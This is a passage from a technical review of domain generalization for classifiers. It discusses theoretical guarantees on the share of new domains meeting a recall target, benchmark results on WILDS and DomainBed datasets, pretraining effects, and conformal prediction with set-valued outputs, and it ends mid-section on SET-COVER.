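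These numbers are needed to guarantee success under the least favourable $Q$ that the assumptions allow, so a model trained on 20 domains can still do well in practice. The assumption of matching covariances may not be essential. In a simulation with a different random covariance matrix in every domain, Tsibulsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on 25 domains, aiming for 90% recall in each. The networks met the target in 92% of new domains with 10 features and in 68% with 50. The simulation had only 25 test domains, but the drop fits a bound that grows with the number of features.

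### A margin between success and failure

Dwork and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion in their 2025 paper without assuming anything about the shape of the domains. They use an error threshold $\tau$ in place of a recall target and seek a model $h$ with $P_{e\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{err}_e(h)\le\tau\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon$. A low average error does not guarantee this, since an average of 0.25 could come from a model that is perfect in three quarters of domains and wrong about every case in the rest.

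Ordinary training (ERM) can therefore choose the wrong model. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, one model has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain, and a second has 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. ERM selects the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But with a threshold of 0.3, the first model succeeds in every domain and the second in only half. Dwork and colleagues instead analyse a learner that compares each model's error in its worst training domain and picks the model with the lowest.

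They assume that at least one model in the class does better than required in every domain, with an error rate below $\tau$ by some margin $\Delta$ ($\alpha$ in the paper). The same margin enters their definition of shattering. A class shatters a set of domains at threshold $\tau$ if, for every subset, it has a model with an error rate below $\tau-\Delta$ in the domains of that subset and above $\tau$ in the rest. An error rate between $\tau-\Delta$ and $\tau$ counts as neither. The size of the largest set that the class can shatter in this sense is the *domain shattering dimension*, $G$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's failure rate in new domains is at most of order

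$$\frac{G\log^2k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

They also prove that $G$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\Delta)$ for any collection of domains, where $d$ is the ordinary VC dimension of the class over data points. So if a class is learnable within one domain, it can also be used to learn a predictor that succeeds in most domains, given enough training domains.

If a class shatters $G$ domains, it has $2^G$ models, one for each subset, and any two of them differ in error rate by more than $\Delta$ in at least one domain. A sample of order $G/\Delta^2$ data points from each domain is enough to reproduce all these error rates to within $\Delta/2$, so no two of the models can give identical answers on the whole combined sample. But a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most about $(eN/d)^d$ different ways, which is fewer than $2^G$ once $G$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log(1/\Delta)$, so the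 class cannot shatter that many domains. The proof needs the margin because without it two models could differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and no sample size would be guaranteed to distinguish them.

The dimension $G$ can be far below this limit when domains resemble each other. Suppose every hospital belongs to one of six types, and each type has a representative hospital where the error rate of any relevant model is within $\Delta/2$ of its error rate at the other hospitals of that type. Then $G$ is at most six, and reaching a failure rate of 10% takes on the order of 60 training hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This may be one reason training on a few dozen domains sometimes works. But $G$, like the ordinary VC dimension, is generally hard to compute, so developers can't easily check whether it is small for their domains.

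### Why "infinite" and "always learnable" are both true

The two sets of results seem to contradict each other. Linear classifiers with two features have a VC dimension of 3. The 2025 bound implies that they should shatter only a limited number of domains, but Theorem 3.6 implies that they can shatter any number. The explanation below is an inference from the two proofs, and neither paper states it.

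In the sliding-window construction, the domains that fail miss the recall target by only

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-\gamma)}{2^{\,n-1}+1},$$

which roughly halves with each added domain. For a 90% target, the gap is as follows:

| Domains shattered | Recall where the model succeeds | Recall where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 89.95% |
| 10 | 90% | 89.998% |
| 20 | 90% | 89.999998% |

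With a margin of one percentage point, all these failures are too close to the target to count. For a smaller margin $\Delta$, the construction works only while the gap exceeds $\Delta$, so the number of domains it can shatter grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$. The 2025 bound grows at the same rate. In Dwork and colleagues' example of a class that reaches their bound, the error rates similarly lie just above and just below 0.3 and move closer together as the number of domains rises. The dimension is finite for any fixed margin above zero but infinite when the margin is zero.

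The 2025 theorems concern the overall error rate, whereas the measure here depends on the recall of each label. If we keep only the tumour cases from each domain, the correct answer to "does this image show a tumour?" is always yes, so the error rate of the model's rule for the label "tumour" is its miss rate. The same holds for any other label. The bound on $G$ holds for any collection of domains, including these reduced ones. Allowing each label a failure rate of $\varepsilon/|\mathcal Y|$, as in the proof of Theorem 3.7, extends the result to min-recall. The required number of domains is then of order $|\mathcal Y|\,d\log(1/\Delta)/\varepsilon$, up to further logarithmic factors.

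With enough training domains, a linear set-valued predictor that beats the recall target by a fixed margin in every one of them will meet the target in most new domains, even if the domains are not Gaussian. Developers who need 90% recall should therefore train for somewhat more, perhaps 93%. A set-valued predictor can always reach the higher level by returning larger sets, but a model that gives one answer may be unable to.

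### A bound on quantiles

Eastwood and colleagues prove a related result for quantile risk, the loss that a model stays within on a fraction $\alpha$ of domains. Let $q_\alpha(h)$ be the true quantile under $Q$ and $\hat q_\alpha(h)$ an estimate from $k$ training domains with $n$ examples each. Their Theorem 4.1, in its simplified form, states that with high probability

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\left|\,q_{\alpha-\varepsilon_2}(h)-\hat q_\alpha(h)\right|\le\varepsilon_1,$$

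where $\varepsilon_1$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and $\varepsilon_2$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. More examples per domain thus make the loss level more accurate, and more domains make the fraction of domains more accurate.

The bound can be stated as a share of domains. Suppose the estimated 95% quantile of a model's loss is 0.08, with $\varepsilon_1=0.02$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.05$. The true 90% quantile is then at most 0.10, so at least 90% of new domains have a loss of 0.10 or less. As with the margin, the model has to do better in training than it needs to do on new domains. The theorem's loss is averaged over all the cases in a domain, so applying the theorem to min-recall would again require treating each label separately.

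Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains. In a simulation, they approximated the true quantiles using 1,000 domains and found that estimates from fewer domains were less accurate. They smooth the distribution of training losses before estimating the quantile. Without smoothing, the estimate could never exceed the largest training loss, which amounts to assuming that no new domain is worse than the worst training domain.

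### Tolerating a few failures in training

All these guarantees need labelled data from many domains, and in medicine labels are expensive. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, show that the total number of labelled examples needed depends heavily on whether the model must succeed in all training domains or only in nearly all. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that learns from data at large research hospitals and must then work in rural areas with little data.

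Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu start without a meta-distribution, so an adversary may choose both the training domains and the new one. No absolute guarantee is possible in this setting, because the training hospitals could all be identical and the new one very different. They therefore compare the learned model with all the models in the class whose error rate is at most $\tau$ in every training domain. In the new domain, the learned model must do at least about as well as the worst of these. This guarantee is strong if success in the training domains carries over to the new one, and empty otherwise.

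As before, they assume that some model in the class has an error rate of at most $\tau-\Delta$ in all $k$ training domains. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is of order

$$\frac{\tau}{\Delta^2}\,k\,d\quad\text{with no failures allowed,}\qquad \frac{\tau}{\Delta^2}\,\frac{d}{\rho}\quad\text{with a share }\rho\text{ allowed to fail.}$$

For a fixed $\rho$, the number of labelled examples required falls from order $dk$ to order $d$ and no longer depends on the number of domains. With $d=513$, $k=1{,}000$, $\tau=0.2$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the first expression gives about 10 million examples. If 5% of the domains may fail, the second gives about 205,000.

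The saving arises because a strict learner has to rule out models that fail in even one training domain, which takes a labelled sample from every domain. A tolerant learner only has to rule out models that fail in more than $\rho k$ domains, and samples from a random selection of domains are enough to detect those.

A further theorem applies this to new domains from a meta-distribution, with two limitations. First, the bound on failures in new domains includes the tolerated share $\rho$, so a 5% tolerance in training raises the bound by 5 percentage points. Second, the number of training domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. A hospital network could therefore label far fewer images in total but would still need access to as many hospitals.

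A small labelled sample from the new hospital does not reduce the worst-case requirement either. It starts to help only at around $d/s^2$ examples, where $s$ is the extra error the guarantee allows. For $d=513$ and $s=0.1$, this is about 51,000 examples, which is enough to train a model on the new hospital's data alone.

### Do real domains come from one meta-distribution?

No theorem can establish that training domains and future domains come from the same $Q$, but this assumption remains standard in newer work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, add a limit on how far any domain may depart from a common reference distribution, because they consider unrestricted domain generalization infeasible. Their bound applies to the average error over domains, which is less informative about the share of domains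 that fail. For example, if the average error rate is 0.05, up to a quarter of domains could have an error rate of 0.2.

Among the three WILDS image datasets, iWildCam comes closest to meeting the assumption because it splits cameras at random, but it supports conclusions only about cameras like those already in the collection. FMoW departs from the assumption by testing on later years, and Camelyon17 does so by testing on a hand-picked hospital. Eastwood and colleagues also caution that WILDS test domains may not be independent draws from the same distribution as the training domains and tend to be harder.

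A modest departure from the assumption can greatly weaken the theorems' guarantee. Suppose a model fails in at most 10% of domains from $Q$, but a fifth of the hospitals that later install it are of a kind not included in $Q$. The model could fail at all of those, so the upper bound on the share of failures rises from 10% to $0.8\times10\%+20\%=28\%$. Developers can look for such a mismatch by testing the model at hospitals that joined later or are in other regions. Poor results there would be evidence against the assumption, but good results would not prove that it holds for untested hospitals.

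## Benchmark experiments with models that give one answer

The theorems cover the worst domains their assumptions allow, so they are of little use for predicting how often a trained model succeeds on real ones. Tsibulsky and colleagues measured this on several WILDS datasets by calculating the share of unseen domains on which a model met a recall target. Their baseline was an ordinary classifier, which gives exactly one label for each input.

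### How the test differs from official WILDS

For the three image datasets, Tsibulsky and colleagues took a ResNet-18 network with general training on images and continued training it on the new data (fine-tuning). In the baseline, ERM, the network makes five passes over the shuffled images from all training domains and minimizes the average *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They drew the domains at random, tested only on domains absent from the training data, and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds.

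| Dataset | One domain | Labels | Training domains | Test domains | Most test images per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | A patient | 2 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| FMoW | A region in one year | 3 | 20 | 18 | 3,000 |
| iWildCam | A camera location | 3 | 80 | 40 | 1,000 |

Camelyon17 departs most from the official benchmark because its domains here are patients instead of hospitals. The dataset has 43 patients from five hospitals, so a random draw of 20 training patients will almost certainly include some from every hospital. Although the test patients are new, the model has probably seen their hospitals' stains and scanners during training. In the WILDS paper, ERM's accuracy was more than 20 points lower at the unseen test hospital than at familiar ones. The share of patients that meet the recall target is therefore likely to be too high if it is measured at familiar hospitals and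 applied to a new one.

Tsibulsky and colleagues kept only three labels each from FMoW and iWildCam. Their FMoW test domains are random combinations of region and year, whereas the official test uses only the latest years. The training data could therefore include Europe in 2012 and 2014 when the test domain is Europe in 2013. For iWildCam, they cropped each photo to remove a border that reveals which camera took it, and they trained on 80 cameras instead of the official 243.

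Fewer labels make a min-recall target easier to reach, but fewer training domains probably make it harder. The results can't be compared with WILDS leaderboard scores.

### Shares at a 90% target

The table gives the ERM results for a recall target of 90%. The ± figures are those in the paper.

| Dataset | Median min-recall | Share of domains meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 63% ± 11 |
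| FMoW | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 8% ± 6 |
| iWildCam | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 71% ± 3 |

On FMoW, the model met the target in one or two of the 18 test domains. This is a poor result for a task with three common categories, and the problem is obvious from the median alone.

The median is much less informative for iWildCam. At a typical camera the model found at least 99% of the photos with each label, but it missed the target at about 12 of the 40 cameras. A median can't reveal such failures if they affect fewer than half of the domains. The medians alone suggest that the iWildCam model is almost perfect and the Camelyon17 model clearly worse, although the shares of domains where they meet the target differ by only eight percentage points.

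The iWildCam share may also overstate reliability because the test excludes labels with fewer than 100 examples in a domain. Testing two labels takes at least 200 photos, and the median camera in the full dataset has only 194, so the test may have covered only one label at many cameras.

The results of Tsibulsky and colleagues for Amazon reviews, with 100 reviewers as test domains, suggest that this happens. ERM had a median min-recall of 1.0 and met the target for 68% of reviewers. A perfect median is hard to believe for a task with five possible star ratings, given ERM's much lower average accuracy in the WILDS paper. The likely explanation, inferred from the published numbers, is that for most reviewers only one rating, probably five stars, had 100 or more reviews, so the model could pass by always predicting it.

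### Near misses and deep failures

The results that Tsibulsky and colleagues report for targets of 80% and 95% help to separate near misses from much worse failures.

| Dataset | Share at 80% | Share at 90% | Share at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 75% | 63% | 48% |
| FMoW | 42% | 8% | 3% |
| iWildCam | 71% | 71% | 70% |

(The appendix tables for the 80% and 95% targets still have "≥ 90%" at the head of the column. This appears to be a copying slip. ERM training takes no account of the target, so the share at a fixed 90% would be roughly the same in every table, but the FMoW figure falls from 42% to 3%.)

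Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the proportion of domains in each band of recall. About a third of the FMoW domains, roughly six, had a min-recall between 80% and 90%. They would meet the target if it were lowered to 80%, and a modest improvement to the model might raise them to 90%. Another 58% of the domains were below 80%.

On iWildCam, almost no camera had a min-recall between 80% and 95%. The 29% of cameras that failed were at least ten percentage points short of the 90% target, so slightly better training would probably bring few of them up to it. A camera can fall this far short when its background or lighting makes one animal unrecognizable to the model, or when its photos are mislabelled, as can happen in bursts.

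The patients in Camelyon17 are spread more evenly, with 25% below 80% recall, 12% from 80% to 90%, 15% from 90% to 95% and 48% above that. Which dataset looks easier depends on the target. Camelyon17 has a slightly higher share that meets the target than iWildCam at 80% (a difference of less than one patient in 20) and a much lower share at 95%.

These bands are approximate because the three targets seem to come from separate runs. For example, the Amazon share is 68% at a 90% target and 69% at a 95% target, which is impossible for a single set of predictions.

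In the paper's simulation with random covariance matrices, most of the domains that missed the 90% recall target may have missed it narrowly. With 10 features, ERM had a median min-recall of 0.88 and met the target in 39% of the new domains. With 50 features, the median was 0.90 and the share was 52%. A two-point difference in the median went with a 13-point difference in the share because the typical domain was close to the target.

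### Training methods designed for new domains

Researchers have proposed many methods that, unlike ERM, take account of which domain an image comes from. Tsibulsky and colleagues tested four of them with DomainBed, a software package and collection of datasets for comparing such methods:

- *IRM* (invariant risk minimization) looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain.
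- *VREx* penalizes differences in average loss between the training domains.
- *MMD* and *CORAL* both push the network to produce similar features in every domain. CORAL compares only how the features vary together, while MMD compares their distributions more generally.

The table gives the share of domains meeting the 90% target, with the median min-recall in brackets. The ERM figures differ slightly from those above.

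| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61% (0.91) | 9% (0.75) | 71% (0.99) |
| IRM | 13% (0.17) | 3% (0.22) | 50% (0.88) |
| VREx | 60% (0.90) | 11% (0.82) | 60% (0.94) |
| MMD | 50% (0.48) | 20% (0.84) | 44% (0.78) |
| CORAL | 50% (0.50) | 18% (0.83) | 68% (0.98) |

No method was best on every dataset, so a developer could not rely on the results from one dataset to choose the best method for another. MMD had the highest share on FMoW and the lowest on iWildCam. ERM was first on Camelyon17 and iWildCam but second to last on FMoW. The FMoW gains are small in absolute terms, since going from 9% to 20% of 18 domains adds only about two domains.

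The medians on Camelyon17 can be misleading. MMD met the target for half of the patients, yet its median min-recall was only 0.48, which can happen when results split into two groups. With 20 patients, the median is the midpoint between the tenth- and eleventh-best results. If these are 0.92 and 0.04, the median is 0.48, although no patient has a result near that value. One more success would move the median above 0.90, while the share of patients meeting the target would rise by only five percentage points.

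IRM's results are so low that poor tuning may be partly responsible. A median of 0.17 on Camelyon17 means that, for a typical patient, the model missed five sixths of the images with one of the two labels. Eastwood and colleagues found that IRM's performance depends heavily on how training starts. On a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time, IRM's accuracy was 52.5% from a random start and 69.7% after an initial phase of ERM. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about these training runs than about the best each method can do.

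### Average loss and quantiles on iWildCam

Tsibulsky and colleagues give medians and shares but no average accuracy, so their tables can't show whether a model with a better average succeeds in fewer domains. Eastwood and colleagues came closer to answering this in an earlier experiment on the official iWildCam split, where they reported the mean and several quantiles of the cross-entropy loss over the 48 test cameras.

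They compared ERM with IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to the training domains with the highest current loss. They also tested their own method, *empirical quantile risk minimization* (EQRM), which trains the model to reduce the loss at a chosen quantile $\alpha$ across the training cameras.

| Method | Mean loss | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | Worst camera | Average accuracy |
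|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 71.5% |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 | 64.1% |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.98 | not given |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.25$ | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.26 | 58.3% |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 73.5% |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 5.45 | 72.0% |
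| EQRM, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 73.3% |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 71.3% |

IRM has a worse mean loss than ERM but better 75% and 90% quantiles. Comparing the share of cameras that meet a loss limit can also favour IRM, depending on the limit. If a loss of up to 2.5 counts as success, IRM succeeds at 90% or more of the cameras, while ERM succeeds at between 75% and 90%. With a stricter limit of 1.0, ERM succeeds at more than half of the cameras and IRM at fewer than half. With a limit of 6, ERM succeeds at every camera, while IRM fails at its worst one.

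The reversal is in loss, however, so it does not establish that IRM would reach a recall target at more cameras. An average loss of 2.5 is poor for any model, since it corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct label. Cross-entropy depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. The loss on a wrong answer is 6.9 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.1%, but only 2.3 if that probability was 10%. A model can therefore make more mistakes and still have a lower loss if it is less confident in them. This may be true of IRM, whose average accuracy is more than seven points below ERM's and whose macro F1 is half as high (15.2% against 30.6%).

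The comparison between ERM and EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ is more convincing. The two models are nearly identical on both official measures, with average accuracies of 71.5% and 71.3% and macro F1 scores of 30.6% and 30.8%. But EQRM's loss is about a quarter lower at the 90% quantile and a third lower at the worst camera. These figures have no error bars, and part of the difference could again come from the models' confidence.

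Training for a given quantile does not always produce the best result at that quantile. The model trained with $\alpha=0.90$ has the lowest loss at the 75% quantile, and the one trained with $\alpha=0.25$ is worse than ERM even at the 25% quantile (0.46 against 0.42). EQRM also tends to have a lower mean loss than ERM, although ERM is trained to minimize the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative.

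They found the more expected trade-off on OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset for predicting the properties of molecules, with 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$, but a higher loss at the 90% quantile (0.13 against 0.11) and in the worst domain (16.04 against 7.16). The quantile is the more trustworthy comparison because domains average only 3.6 molecules, so a single molecule can determine the worst-domain loss.

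A direct comparison between average accuracy and a share is possible for TerraIncognita, a camera-trap dataset in DomainBed with four locations. Eastwood and colleagues list the accuracy at each location when the other three supply the training data:

| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.8% | 42.1% | 56.9% | 35.7% | 46.1% |
| IRM | 54.6% | 39.8% | 56.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% |

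IRM has the higher average, but it meets an accuracy target of 40% at two of the four locations, while ERM meets it at three. With a target of 39%, IRM succeeds at all four and ERM still at three. The ranking by share therefore depends on differences smaller than the variation between runs, and Eastwood and colleagues consider four to six domains too few for a meaningful comparison of quantiles. Still, the example shows that the average and the share can rank methods differently on real results, and that a one-point change in the target can remove the difference.

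### Does better accuracy on familiar data help everywhere?

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on familiar data, because they have no labelled data from the places where people will later use the model. If models with higher accuracy on familiar data were also more accurate in each new domain, the model they chose would meet any accuracy target in the highest share of domains, and counting failures by domain would matter less.

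Miller and colleagues provided the main evidence for something close to this in 2021. They trained a wide range of models and plotted each one's accuracy on unfamiliar test data against its accuracy on familiar test data. After rescaling both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, they often found that the models lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. For 162 models on FMoW, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation ($R^2=0.984$). On iWildCam, $R^2$ was 0.881 for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch. Camelyon17 was an exception, with widely scattered results at the unseen hospital.

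These lines describe pooled test data or, for FMoW, the worst region, so some parts of the test data may not follow the same trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* by searching for images on which the trend reverses. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that helps a model on familiar data but misleads it elsewhere, such as recognizing an animal by the daylight in which a camera usually photographed it. A model that relies more on such a pattern could improve on familiar data and get worse on some new images.

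Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same familiar data. Let $a_i$ be the familiar accuracy of model $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if that model classifies new image $j$ correctly and 0 if it does not. OODSelect searches for a set $s$ of $S$ images that makes the correlation across models as negative as possible:

$$\min_{|s|=S}\;\operatorname{corr}_i\left(\Phi^{-1}(a_i),\;\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac1S\sum_{j\in s}z_{ij}\Big)\right).$$

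There are far too many possible sets of images to try, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights step by step. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the search with another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

The table lists the largest sets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

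| Test data | Correlation, all test data | Size of selected set | Correlation, selected set | Rank correlation, selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one institution | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
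| TerraIncognita, location L46 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

On a set of more than three quarters of the chest X-rays, models with better accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse, even though the correlation over all the X-rays was strongly positive. In PACS, a dataset where models train on photos, paintings and cartoons and then have to recognize objects in sketches, the largest such set was only 6% of the images.

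The reversal is unlikely to be a chance result of searching for images that reverse the trend, because it also appeared in models that played no part in choosing the images, and random sets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The selected images were also not simply the hardest. Sets of the same size made up of the most frequently misclassified examples had a positive correlation in four of the five rows in the table, and a weak negative one of −0.22 for TerraIncognita.

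The headline figure of 41% makes the result for hospital 5 in Camelyon17 look stronger than it is. The hospital's rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative correlation of −0.62. Both correlations are clearly negative only for smaller sets, such as one of 15,000 images (−0.58 and −0.71), about 10% of the hospital's data. Salaudeen and colleagues state that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which fits the chest X-ray results better than the results for this hospital.

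The selected groups of chest X-rays differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how common certain conditions of the lung lining are. At location L46 in TerraIncognita, the selected photos include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photos left out tend to show centred animals in daylight.

These are sets of images, not domains. All the selected Camelyon17 images in a row of the table come from one hospital, which would count as a single success or failure, so the study does not estimate how many hospitals a model fails in. It does suggest that choosing the model with the best familiar accuracy could lower the share of successful domains, because some hospitals may mostly treat patients like those in the selected groups. The study does not test the lines that Miller and colleagues found for FMoW and iWildCam, because it includes neither dataset.

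### Models with large-scale pretraining

ResNet-18 is a small network by current standards. Many newer methods start from CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions from hundreds of millions of examples. Such *pretraining* greatly improves average scores on new domains, but the gain could come mainly from images that the model already handled well before it saw the training domains.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined this on five DomainBed datasets, including TerraIncognita. They started from an open version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP represents images and texts as lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how closely an image matches a text such as "a photo of a bobcat". Before any fine-tuning, they scored every image by its similarity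 to its correct label. They called images scoring above 0.21 well aligned and those below poorly aligned. They left out images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

They then fine-tuned the model in different ways on the complete training domains and tested it on each group of images in the unseen domain. The best single method, CLIPood, limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pretrained state. The table gives average accuracies.

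| | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, five datasets | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, five datasets | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| ERM, TerraIncognita | 39.0% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
| CLIPood, TerraIncognita | 58.5% | 63.5% | 19.9% |
| Trained on all domains, TerraIncognita | 92.4% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

On TerraIncognita, CLIPood improved on ERM by more than 21 points for well-aligned photos but by only about three for poorly aligned ones. The poorly aligned photos can be classified, since a model that also trained on photos from the test location got 83.2% of them right. The difference between the two groups barely shows in the overall average because, judging by how the three averages relate, only about a tenth of the photos are poorly aligned. Even getting all of those wrong would lower the average by only about ten points.

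Part of the gap results from how Teterwak and colleagues divided the images. They set the threshold at 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise sharply there, a choice they describe as somewhat subjective. A different threshold would change the figures, but the choice of threshold does not explain why CLIPood's advantage almost disappears in one group.

Low alignment could reduce min-recall more than average accuracy. In TerraIncognita, the mix of species differs substantially between the two groups, so some species are much more likely than others to be poorly aligned. A camera misses the target if recall is poor for just one species. Teterwak and colleagues don't report recall by species or results by camera, so this remains a prediction.

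Salaudeen and colleagues also tested pretrained models that match images with text, without fine-tuning them. On the images where the trend had reversed for other models, these models' accuracy had a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on familiar images (0.84 for TerraIncognita, 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17). Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. They had not trained these models on the "familiar" images, so both groups of images may have been equally new to the models. Or, because the datasets are public, both groups may have been in the pretraining data.

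Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photos, did not strengthen the link between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17. Strong data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, considerably reduced the scatter at the unseen hospital but did not remove it.

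## Benchmark experiments with models that may give several answers

The correct label for the same image can differ between hospitals. Suppose dark purple tissue is a sign of tumour at one hospital, but the staining process at another turns healthy tissue dark purple. A model that gives one answer and can't tell the hospitals apart will be wrong at one of them, however much data it trains on. If it can answer {tumour, no tumour} instead, its answer includes the correct label at both hospitals, and a pathologist makes the decision.

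Tsibulsky and colleagues make this argument for domain generalization in general. When the relationship between inputs and labels changes from domain to domain, there may be no single answer that is best in all of them. Methods such as IRM rely only on features that behave the same way in every domain, so they can discard useful information. For example, few doctors would want a diagnosis system with 60% accuracy, even if its accuracy were the same in every hospital.

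Recall alone can't measure the benefit of larger sets, because a model that always lists every label has perfect recall but is useless. A helpful baseline is a model that ignores the image and includes each label with a fixed probability $p$. Its recall is about $p$ for every label in every domain, and its average set size is $p$ times the number of labels. In a task with two labels, sets that average 1.8 labels can therefore give 90% recall without using the image.

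### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for turning an ordinary classifier into one that returns a set of labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct label. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) describes the common "split" version. Developers set aside some labelled cases, called the *calibration set*, and train the classifier on the rest. The classifier scores every label, giving higher scores to labels that fit the input better. The developers note the score of the correct label in each calibration case and choose a threshold near the bottom of these scores. For a new input, the model returns every label whose score reaches the threshold.

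With 99 calibration cases and a goal of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10%. With $n$ calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th lowest score, and the set $C(X)$ satisfies

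$$P\left[\,Y\in C(X)\,\right]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

This holds for any classifier and any distribution of the data. A poor classifier produces larger sets, but the guarantee remains valid.

The probability on the left is the *coverage*, the fraction of cases whose set includes the correct label. It averages over labels, so a model can have 90% coverage and still miss most cases of a rare disease. To guarantee recall, developers can calibrate each label separately, using only the calibration cases that truly have that label.

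The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. A domain shift breaks this condition. Zou and Liu simulated a slight shift in a task where the model predicts a number and the sets are intervals. Over 1,000 runs at each of six coverage levels, coverage in the new domain typically fell below the intended level. They also point out that only a model that always returns every label can guarantee coverage in every conceivable domain. A useful guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how new domains relate to the training domains.

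### Pooled calibration and robust conformal

Tsibulsky and colleagues tested two ways of calibrating over several domains, both starting from the scores of their ERM classifier. They adapted *pooled calibration* from a 2018 method by Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas for predicting numbers. Pooled calibration sets one threshold per label so that recall for that label averages 90% over domains. The train-calibrated form uses the same data for training and calibration, while the cross-validated form calibrates on domains that the classifier did not train on.

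Average recall of 90% across domains does not ensure that most domains meet a 90% target. If recall for a label varies symmetrically around 90%, half of the domains fall short. If three labels vary this way independently, only one domain in eight would meet the target for all three.

*Robust conformal* calculates a separate threshold for each label in each training domain. Let $f(x)_y$ be the classifier's score for label $y$, and let $t_{e,y}$ be the threshold that gives 90% recall for $y$ in training domain $e$. The model includes a label if its score exceeds the threshold of any training domain, which is the same as exceeding the lowest one:

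$$y\in h(x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(x)_y>\min_{e}\,t_{e,y}.$$

A single difficult training domain can therefore enlarge the answers everywhere.

Zou and Liu derive a similar rule from a different assumption. They limit how far the new domain may be from some mixture of the training domains, measured by a statistical distance called an $f$-divergence. If the allowed distance is zero, their threshold is the lowest of the training domains' thresholds, although they calibrate all labels together. This threshold guarantees coverage in any mixture of the training domains. Allowing a positive distance lowers the threshold further and makes the sets larger.

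### SET-COVER

Both calibration methods leave the classifier as it is and change only the thresholds. Tsibulsky and colleagues also propose SET-COVER, which trains the network itself to return small sets that meet the recall target in each training domain. If $S$ is the training data, $N$ the number of examples in it and $G_{e,y}$ the examples from domain $e$ with label $y$, the problem is

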